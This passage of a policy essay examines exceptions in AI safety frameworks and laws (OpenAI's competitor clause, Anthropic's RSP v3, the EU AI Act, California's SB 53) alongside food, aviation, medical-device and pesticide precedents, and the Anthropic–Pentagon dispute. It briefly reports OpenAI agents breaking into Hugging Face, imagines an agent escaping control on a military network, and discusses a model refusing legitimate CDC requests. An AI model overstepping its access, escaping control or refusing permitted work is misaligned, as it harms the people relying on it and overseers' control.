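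Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and they often leave unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for helping companies learn than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

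The researchers acknowledge that the scores involve judgement and measure what a company has written, which may be better or worse than what it does. The benchmark also comes from industries with decades of accidents and data to learn from, so low marks for a young industry are not surprising. Discretion can also be useful when nobody yet knows which safeguard will work.

The xAI case also suggests that exact thresholds are of limited use if the company can decide afterwards which models they cover. xAI set a 50% ceiling on a named benchmark, the kind of measurable threshold that most frameworks lack, and still released a model well above it.

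### Food ingredients that companies declare safe

American food law has had a self-judged exception since 1958. Congress required companies to get FDA approval for food additives, but it defined "food additive" to exclude substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe. This made sense for ingredients such as salt and vinegar, but the law also let a company decide for itself that a new ingredient met the standard and sell it without telling the FDA. The agency has long invited companies to report these decisions, but reporting is voluntary.

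In a 2013 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined who made the safety judgements in 451 notices that companies had sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. Employees of the manufacturer made 22.4% of the judgements, and employees of a consulting firm that the manufacturer chose made 13.3%. Expert panels made the remaining 64.3%, but the manufacturer or its consultant had picked each panel. One person served on 128 of the 290 panels.

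The study did not test whether the ingredients were dangerous, and a paid expert can still be right. It also covered only companies that had chosen to notify the FDA. Researchers have estimated that companies declared about 1,000 other substances safe without notifying the FDA, which may not know that those judgements were made.

Tara flour, made from the seeds of a South American tree, shows how late the check can come. In 2022, nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a lentil product that contained it, and more than 130 went to hospital. The FDA did not prove that the flour was the cause, but in 2024 it concluded that the flour did not qualify as generally recognized as safe.

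Reform has been slow. A federal court upheld the voluntary system in 2021. In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending self-declaration without notice, and later that year the agency listed a proposed rule to make notices mandatory. At the end of 2025, companies could still declare an ingredient safe without telling anyone. If notices became mandatory, companies would still make the first judgement, but the FDA would at least know which judgements to check.

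GPT-5.3-Codex had more public scrutiny than many of these ingredients because OpenAI published its reasoning on the day of release, so critics could dispute it within days. In both cases, though, the product was already on sale when outsiders could first object.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of treating a new product as an update. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in March 2017 as a change to that aircraft. Under the rules for changed designs, a manufacturer can often keep to older standards for parts it has not significantly altered. The FAA let Boeing keep an older style of cockpit warnings, and pilots who already flew the 737 could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training.

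The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. According to a later investigation by the US House transportation committee, Boeing staff worried in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and training. They proposed describing it as part of an existing system. Boeing later made MCAS much stronger, and it left the software out of the pilots' manual.

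MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Investigators blamed more than the classification. In its 2020 report, the House committee criticized Boeing's technical assumptions and concealment of information, and the FAA's weak oversight. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA had not assessed MCAS as a complete function, partly because it received fragmented information. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about the software. By November 2016 the FAA had also delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing employees authorized to act on the agency's behalf.

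An expert committee appointed by the Department of Transportation found that certifying the MAX as an entirely new type, rather than as an update, would not necessarily have made it safer. That may be right, since a company that hides information can mislead either kind of review. But the update route gave Boeing a reason to play down what was new, because by admitting it Boeing could have lost the savings in testing and training that made the aircraft attractive to airlines.

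In 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could no longer approve aircraft with the older cockpit warnings. Two more versions of the MAX missed the deadline, and Congress exempted them in return for safety improvements.

Google's original answer on Deep Think was that the underlying model was old, so the old evidence still applied. Certification by update uses the same reasoning, but Boeing needed a regulator to accept its classification, while Google could decide for itself.

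### What only the developer knows

Companies have a good argument for judging their own models. They see the training data, the internal versions and the failed experiments, and they usually built the tests. Gallagher accepts that there was a reasonable case for letting them lead, because conventional regulation could not keep pace. She also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers SB 53's lack of prescriptive standards arguably a strength while the technology changes so fast. Similarly, the FAA delegates work to manufacturers because it could not easily employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft.

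But only some of the questions in these disputes required inside knowledge to answer. Anyone can read OpenAI's table and judge what it requires. xAI published its limit and its result. Only Google knew which model was behind Deep Think, but it could have disclosed that without explaining how the model worked.

Outsiders also had evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. OpenAI had given early access to American and British government testers and to private ones. These testers could give a second opinion on whether the exception applied, even if they knew less than OpenAI, but under the framework OpenAI could decide without one.

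A developer also has a motive to find that its own model is safe. Under a strict rule, a finding that the model is dangerous could delay a product while competitors keep selling theirs. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

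Companies sometimes decide against their own commercial interest. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without proof that it had reached that level. It later rated Astra Critical, which brought stricter safeguards and slowed its work. The Astra decision came after a public break-in and weeks of criticism, so it is hard to tell how OpenAI would have classified the model without public scrutiny.

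## Exceptions for risks that others already create

A company can accept that its model is dangerous and still argue for weaker safeguards on the grounds that people can already get the same help from a rival's model or a public website. If so, withholding that help may protect nobody. This argument is about *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what the world already faces, rather than *absolute risk*, which is all the harm the model could do regardless of what else exists.

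### OpenAI's competitor clause

The escape clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies when another developer has a system with High or Critical capability and lacks safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that category of capability, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
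- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The public acknowledgement is a valuable condition because companies can use many other exceptions without telling anyone. But OpenAI makes both judgements itself, and "more protective" is easy to satisfy if the rival has almost no safeguards. The framework also covers a rival that has developed a dangerous system without releasing it, whereas the summary in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions only releases. Outsiders could hardly check a claim about an unreleased model, since they can't test it.

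Open-weight models may meet the trigger fairly often, since anyone can remove their safeguards. If they stay only months behind closed models, OpenAI could cite an equivalent without safeguards for most of its High-capability models within a year. Its judgement about overall risk would then be the main limit on its use of the exception.

Another passage in the framework allows a similar comparison with fewer conditions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The passage does not require OpenAI to announce anything or to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without using the competitor clause.

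OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change under the clause, and its safeguards became stricter in 2026. It is now rewriting the framework and may drop the clause. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), chief scientist Jakob Pachocki spoke of the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". That could be a reason either to keep the clause or to tighten it.

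### Anthropic's change from version 2 to version 3

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how the escape clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) widened. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, under version 2, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in urging the US government to act.

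Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause if the company could not keep risk at an acceptable level. Under version 2, Anthropic committed to strict future safeguards but could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now commits to more modest ones and promises stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead. It still promises unconditionally to maintain its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. Version 2 also required Anthropic to protect more capable models against theft by governments, which version 3 only recommends for the whole industry.

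In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay its work if necessary, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
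| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. It requires a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that probably comes from automated research. The commitment to match careful competitors also applies only with strong evidence about all competitors, so it does not apply if even one developer is careless or secretive. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. The promise to adopt better safeguards is easier to use, and under it a rival's conduct can only strengthen Anthropic's protections.

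If Anthropic goes ahead partly because its marginal risk is low, while the industry's absolute risk is high, its Risk Report must compare competitors' models and safeguards with its own and describe how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also set out any benefits of continuing and what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy approve the report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must approve it too.

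These procedures would make the exception more visible, but they do not set a level of absolute risk at which Anthropic must stop. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit.

### Karnofsky's account and the critics' answer

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) how strict thresholds created pressure to find that models were safe. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would be capable enough that the old policy seemed to require protecting them from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without a pause, possibly of several years, or a similarly large sacrifice. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore have greatly damaged the company while, in his view, doing the public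 little good.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would alert the world, because of a "grey zone" in which a company can prove neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic activated stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping with biological weapons. More than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a large randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Pausing on such evidence might look like a false alarm, and he thought some companies close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity.

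Anthropic could instead have defined its future safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It could also have kept the old text until it needed the escape clause, but Karnofsky feared that using the clause would alarm nobody and would lead other developers to think they could drop commitments that became inconvenient.

He thinks some demanding targets are useful. He believes the old policy made Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons than they would otherwise have been, and he attributes this to an ambitious but achievable goal.

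Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organization, were initially quite critical of version 3. They argue that the pause commitment made releasing a model without adequate protection more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning. In their view, a report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release would not get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adopting the new reports. They add that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They say it could also have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

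On balance they still prefer version 3 to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, partly because the old escape clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it was not.

That incentive remains in version 3, because Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead. The pressure has partly moved from whether a model is dangerous to whether it is more dangerous than what others have. Karnofsky is probably right that staff can admit a danger more easily if doing so does not stop their work. But critics worry that an honest report may then change nothing.

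### Existing models and public information in the law

The EU's Code of Practice gives lighter treatment to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a particular systemic risk. To qualify, a new model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant tests, within a negligible margin of error.
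- No known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards would be likely to increase the risk.

The developer can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code generally requires for that risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025 or have completed a full assessment, and the developer must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so it will usually be one of the developer's own models rather than a rival's.

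Another provision of the Code, its security commitment, does rely on dangers that already exist. It exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But a closed model could be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task. The exemption will also cover more closed models as open models improve.

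California's SB 53 excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any risk from information in a model's output if that information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation ...". Foundation models are general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. A developer can therefore point to a chemistry textbook as the other source, but not to a rival's chatbot.

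The exclusion covers only information, so a cyberattack by the model itself still counts. If a model gathers scattered facts into a plan that suits a beginner's equipment, the result is probably not "substantially similar" to the separate sources, though the developer is the first to judge this. One weakness is that people can post a model's answers on a website, and the developer could then argue that the information is available from a source other than a model.

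OpenAI and Anthropic use fixed dates in some of their capability thresholds. OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. Without a fixed date, each new model could look harmless because it adds little to the help that earlier models already provide. But the fixed dates apply only when the companies judge whether a model is dangerous. Both can still consider their rivals when they decide which safeguards it needs.

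### Testing the argument

The case for relaxing a safeguard because others create the same risk has four premises:

1. Another source offers the same dangerous capability without comparable safeguards.
2. The harm that the safeguard would prevent would happen anyway through that source.
3. The safeguard costs enough to matter.
4. Relaxing it does not lead other developers to relax theirs.

Testers can check an open-weight model's capability directly, but a closed rival's safeguards are harder to judge from outside. Public benchmarks can also be misleading, because open models lag further behind closed ones on private tests than on public tests. A company that relied on public scores could conclude several months too early that a dangerous ability was already freely available.

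These exceptions assume that the harm would happen anyway, which is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If one chatbot refuses a determined attacker, they can download another model. A less determined attacker may give up, so a safeguard on a popular product can still prevent harm. The assumption fails when the model itself causes the harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the existence of equally capable models elsewhere didn't reduce the damage. Unmonitored agents at one company add to the risk from unmonitored agents at another. Even so, OpenAI's competitor clause can apply to safeguards against misalignment, and Anthropic's marginal-risk procedure doesn't exclude them either.

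The burden of a safeguard ranges from slightly slower answers to years without a new model. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this has not yet happened. This is a serious argument against a long pause by one company, although any developer can claim that it should be the one to stay ahead. The argument is weak against a filter or monitor that uses a few per cent of computing power. Version 3 partly reflects this difference by keeping Anthropic's existing protections unconditional.

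### Five developers that relax in turn

To examine the premise about other developers' reactions, suppose five developers each create 1 unit of risk with safeguards and 5 units without. All five start with safeguards, then drop them one after another, each citing those that already have.

| Developers without safeguards | Total risk | Increase over the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | |
| 1 | 9 | 80% |
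| 2 | 13 | 44% |
| 3 | 17 | 31% |
| 4 | 21 | 24% |
| 5 | 25 | 19% |

Every step adds the same 4 units, but each looks easier to excuse than the one before because the total keeps growing. The last step would still equal 80% of the original total of 5.

Suppose each company promises, as OpenAI does, not to increase overall risk "meaningfully", and takes that to mean by 25% or more. The promise would rule out the first three steps but allow the last two. Once three companies had ignored the promise, the others could add to the risk without breaking it.

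OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would help only if the difference were large. If the first of five developers goes to 5 units of risk and each of the others stays 0.1 units below the one before, the total is 24 instead of 25. Once all five have dropped their safeguards, one developer that restores its own reduces the total by only 16%.

The example assumes that the developers are equally risky, that the total risk is the sum of their risks, and that each compares the risk it would add with the current total. If attackers can switch freely between models, the first developer to relax its safeguards adds most of the risk and the other four add little, so the marginal-risk argument would hold for those four. But none of them would reduce the risk much by restoring its safeguards alone, so safeguards could stay relaxed across the industry.

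Nobody appears to have documented such a slide among AI developers. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection when it adopted version 3.

### Substantially equivalent medical devices

Since 1976, American law has let manufacturers compare new medical devices with old ones. Makers of the riskiest new devices generally need full approval from the FDA, which requires evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. But a manufacturer can often avoid this by showing that its device is *substantially equivalent* to one already legally on the market (the predicate). The two devices must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full review and only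 20 on an equivalence review.

The first predicates were devices sold before the 1976 law, and the FDA had never assessed most of them for safety. Each device the agency clears can then serve as a predicate for another.

The FDA cleared the ASR XL, a hip implant from the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, without a clinical trial. The implant had a metal ball that moved inside a metal cup. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced it back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Those devices included metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed.

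DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after British data showed that about one in eight patients with the XL needed another operation within five years. About 93,000 people worldwide had received an ASR implant. The United States did require full approval for a related version for resurfacing the hip joint, and the FDA declined to approve it in 2009.

One implant is weak evidence about the system as a whole. A 2011 study by Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA believed the device could cause serious harm or death. Of these devices, 80 (71%) had reached the market through equivalence and 21 (19%) through full approval. Most of the rest were exempt from review.

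The study shows that many dangerous failures involved devices that had never needed full approval, but it does not show that the equivalence route was more dangerous per device. The FDA was clearing about 3,000 devices a year through equivalence and fully approving only a few dozen, so a device from the equivalence route was less likely to be among the recalls. Recall rates are not a fair comparison, though, because full approval covers the riskiest products, such as heart valves. Some recalls also result from manufacturing faults that no review before sale would find.

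In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the equivalence route, because comparing a new device with an earlier one doesn't generally establish that the new one is safe. The FDA kept the route, but in 2016 it required full approval for metal-on-metal hip implants.

The Code of Practice has a similar starting point, since models from before July 2025 can serve as references without the assessment that the Code requires of later models. It protects better against gradual change, because a new model must not score meaningfully higher than its reference. Small errors could still build up if each model became the reference for the next, but a developer could avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one that outsiders fully evaluated.

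Competitor clauses have a weaker basis than either device regulation or the Code. A device manufacturer has to match a product that is legally on sale, and a developer using the Code has to match a model whose risks it has no reason to think unacceptable. Under OpenAI's clause, the comparison is with a system that lacks adequate safeguards and that nobody needs to have judged safe.

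## National security and emergency exceptions

Governments also write exceptions for their own activities. Some are standing exclusions for a whole class of activity, such as military use. Others are temporary powers that let officials skip a safeguard in an emergency. A standing exclusion applies automatically, but someone normally has to decide that an emergency exists before officials can use an emergency power, and lawmakers can attach a time limit and a review to that decision.

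### Military and national security uses in the EU

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by ministries or private contractors. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed" for these purposes, but the legal text also exempts an army's military use of an ordinary commercial product.

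According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law is a better framework for military AI. The recital also covers systems with both military and civilian uses:

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a targeting system only to armed forces | No |
| A company sells one image-analysis system to both an army and the police | Yes, the company must comply, but the army's own use stays outside |
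| An army uses a product built for civilians | Not to the military use; the company keeps its duties for civilian sales |
| An army lends a military system to the police or a relief agency, even temporarily | Yes, and the borrower must make sure the system complies |

The rule for borrowed systems closes an obvious loophole but may be hard to comply with, because a relief agency would have to vouch for a system that it did not build and whose documentation may be secret.

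The exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, whereas the Act's research exclusion mentions both. A developer that sells a model commercially therefore still has its duties for that model when a defence ministry becomes a customer. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) describes the Act as excluding defence entirely, which is a slight overstatement.

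The hardest boundary to draw is between national security, which the Act excludes, and public security, which it covers and which includes ordinary policing. A counter-terrorism unit may use the same software for both. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held, in cases about phone and internet data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. It reserved the term for threats, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilize a country's basic structures. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that this case law may limit the exclusion, but that the Act does too little to resolve the uncertainty. Nobody has to notify a regulator before relying on the exclusion, so doubtful cases may never reach a court.

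### Lawful federal activity under SB 53

SB 53 does not count risks from lawful federal activity as catastrophic, but it still covers the developer. The act otherwise counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

A developer that sells a frontier model to the Air Force must still publish a framework and a transparency report if it meets the usual conditions. It does not have to assess the risk that the Air Force will lawfully use the model to plan a strike that kills many people, but it must assess the risk that a foreign government will steal the model from the company, because that theft is not federal activity. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers an agent that escapes control on a military network, because the government may be using the agent lawfully while the agent does something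 nobody authorized.

The US Constitution sharply limits state control over federal activity, so California could hardly regulate military operations even without the exclusion. To that extent, the exclusion only confirms what courts would probably hold. The clause on federal contracts may have more effect. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so the two parties can in effect write an exception that California's legislature never considered.

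### Usage policies for government customers

Since these laws do not cover most military use, limits on it depend largely on the terms that companies set for their customers. OpenAI dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

Anthropic kept its general rules but made exceptions for some government users. In June 2024 it began letting selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. By January 2026, its terms for military users also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

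According to the order, Anthropic also has little control after delivery. In the commercial version of Claude, automated safeguards can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The company cannot read the military's prompts or enforce its terms by technical means, so the two remaining limits depended on the military following its contract.

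The public usually cannot read these contracts either. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that the news site The Intercept had sued to obtain.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In the autumn of 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that surveillance law was written before AI could do what it now can with information about Americans.

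On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for agencies such as the Defense Department to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

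Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different statutes. The results so far conflict:

- On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company's speech, denied it due process and misused the first statute. The department could choose another supplier, she wrote, but could not impose these penalties.
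- On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the statute did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk.

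On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to do so.

Without waiting for the courts, the department had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September 10, as Constantin reported. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) expected the rest to follow within weeks. Hegseth had told the company in February that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and a limit that only one supplier insists on protects little if the customer can switch to another.

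### Who should decide on military uses

The government's best argument is that a supplier's restrictions could make AI models unreliable. In the appeals court's opinion, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas described the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

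Anthropic gave Judge Lin evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has it, and the government did not rebut this. This addresses the fear of a remote shutdown, but a model could still refuse a request because of its training, without any action by its developer. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from its staff. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix this, but soldiers in combat could not wait for a similar fix.

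Emil Michael, the department's lead negotiator, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to a red line if the department called for permission in real time. He took this as a demand for a role in operational decisions. If his account is right, the offer would have worked poorly in combat, where there might not be time to call. The parties could have let the military act first and report to an agreed reviewer afterwards. That would have avoided the delay, but it would not have resolved Hegseth's objection to any supplier having a veto.

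"All lawful uses" is a broad exemption, and the department that benefits from it is the first to judge what is lawful. The department is still bound by the Constitution, surveillance statutes and its own policies, but it can change those policies without asking Congress. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain systems, but the deputy secretary can waive most of that review for urgent military need.

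Anthropic's limits also had a weakness, because a private company had written them and could loosen them, as it had already done for cyber operations. In its request for a rehearing, the company warned that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If firms are punished for refusing, fewer suppliers will insist on limits, and military use will depend even more on rules the government applies to itself.

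### Emergency use before an assessment

The EU AI Act also grants emergency powers, but with more conditions. Normally, a high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before anyone sells or uses it. Article 46 allows earlier use for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect people's life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure*, a national market surveillance authority can permit this on a justified request, for a limited period while the assessment continues.

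The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. It must also inform the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within 15 days, the authorization counts as justified. If a state or the Commission objects, the Commission decides whether the authorization is justified, and the national authority must withdraw it if it is not.

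In urgent cases, police and civil protection services can start using a system before it is authorized, as long as they request authorization during or after its use, without undue delay.

Article 46 relaxes the order of the steps much more than the standard. Its main weakness is that it sets no maximum period, so an authority could keep extending its permission if the assessment took a long time, although the Act requires the assessment to finish without undue delay. The article will have little practical use until December 2, 2027, when the requirements for the first large group of high-risk systems start to apply under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

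### Urgent use of live facial recognition

Article 5 of the Act prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law allowing these uses.

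A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an urgent case, the police can begin without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

| Power | Who authorizes | Time limit | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 46, normal route | Market surveillance authority | A limited period, with no fixed maximum | The system must wait for its assessment |
| Article 46, urgent route | The same authority, during or after use | Request without undue delay | Police or civil protection services stop at once and discard all results |
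| Article 5, urgent route | Judge or independent authority, after use has begun | Request within 24 hours | Police stop at once and delete all data and results |

The 24-hour limit applies only to the request for approval. The Act sets no deadline for the decision, although national law may set one. Suppose police receive a bomb threat at 9 a.m. on a Friday and start scanning faces at a railway station. If they file their request early on Saturday and a judge refuses it on Monday afternoon, they will have scanned travellers without approval for more than three days.

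Deleting the results prevents their later use, but it can't undo an arrest. The Act partly addresses this by prohibiting decisions based only on the system's output if they harm a person legally. Deletion also removes much of the incentive to invent an emergency, since the police lose whatever they gained. Statewatch's *Cop out* warns more broadly that police AI can make discriminatory institutions look technically objective, a problem that a time limit doesn't address.

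### Emergency overrides in company frameworks

The current frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI do not appear to let the companies suspend their safeguards because of a war, a pandemic or another public emergency. The closest precedent, the "extreme emergency" clause in Anthropic's 2023 policy, was about a reckless rival. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an emergency procedure, but instead of relaxing safeguards, it lets the company's Safety Advisory Group fast-track its review of a risk of severe harm that develops quickly.

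A health agency in a pandemic might well need help with a pathogen when a model's filters block requests about it. The CDC case suggests that a company can vet the agency and adjust the safeguards for it alone. That is safer than a general override because other users keep the normal protections. It works only if the company can vet the agency quickly, so vetting it before an emergency would make sense.

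### The case for emergency powers

Some dangers develop faster than a regulator can complete a review, and people can die during the delay. Security agencies hold information that they cannot share with an ordinary regulator, and they answer to ministers, legislatures and courts through other channels. Legislators cannot foresee every crisis, so a broadly worded power may be more useful than a list of specific emergencies.

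These arguments justify a power for urgent, temporary events. They are much weaker for a problem that returns every summer or a cost a company has known about for years. Two American environmental laws show how officials can stretch such powers when the conditions for using them are easy to meet.

### Pesticide emergencies that return every year

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must normally register a pesticide for a particular crop before farmers use it. Under section 18 of the federal pesticide law, the EPA can exempt a state or federal agency in an emergency, which its regulations define as an "urgent, non-routine situation". Most of these exemptions last up to a year. In a crisis, a state can authorize use on its own for up to 15 days, and for longer if it also applies to the EPA.

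Emergency exemptions can become routine, as they did for sulfoxaflor, an insecticide that is highly toxic to bees. A federal appeals court cancelled its registration in 2015 because the EPA lacked adequate data on bees. The EPA registered it again in 2016 for fewer uses, leaving out cotton and sorghum, which attract bees, but kept granting emergency exemptions for both crops. In June 2019 it approved emergency use in 11 states. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that opposed the approvals, said they covered nearly 14 million acres. It counted ten states that had received such approvals for at least four years in a row and five that had received them for at least six.

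Farmers did have a real problem, because an aphid that had begun attacking sorghum in 2013 could destroy a crop and few registered products worked well against it. But by the fourth year, the aphid was no longer unexpected. A 2006 change to the EPA's rules even let states renew some exemptions for a second and third year by certifying that the emergency continued. In July 2019 the agency gave sulfoxaflor full approval for both crops. In 2022 an appeals court held that the agency had done so without the review that the Endangered Species Act required, but left the approval in place.

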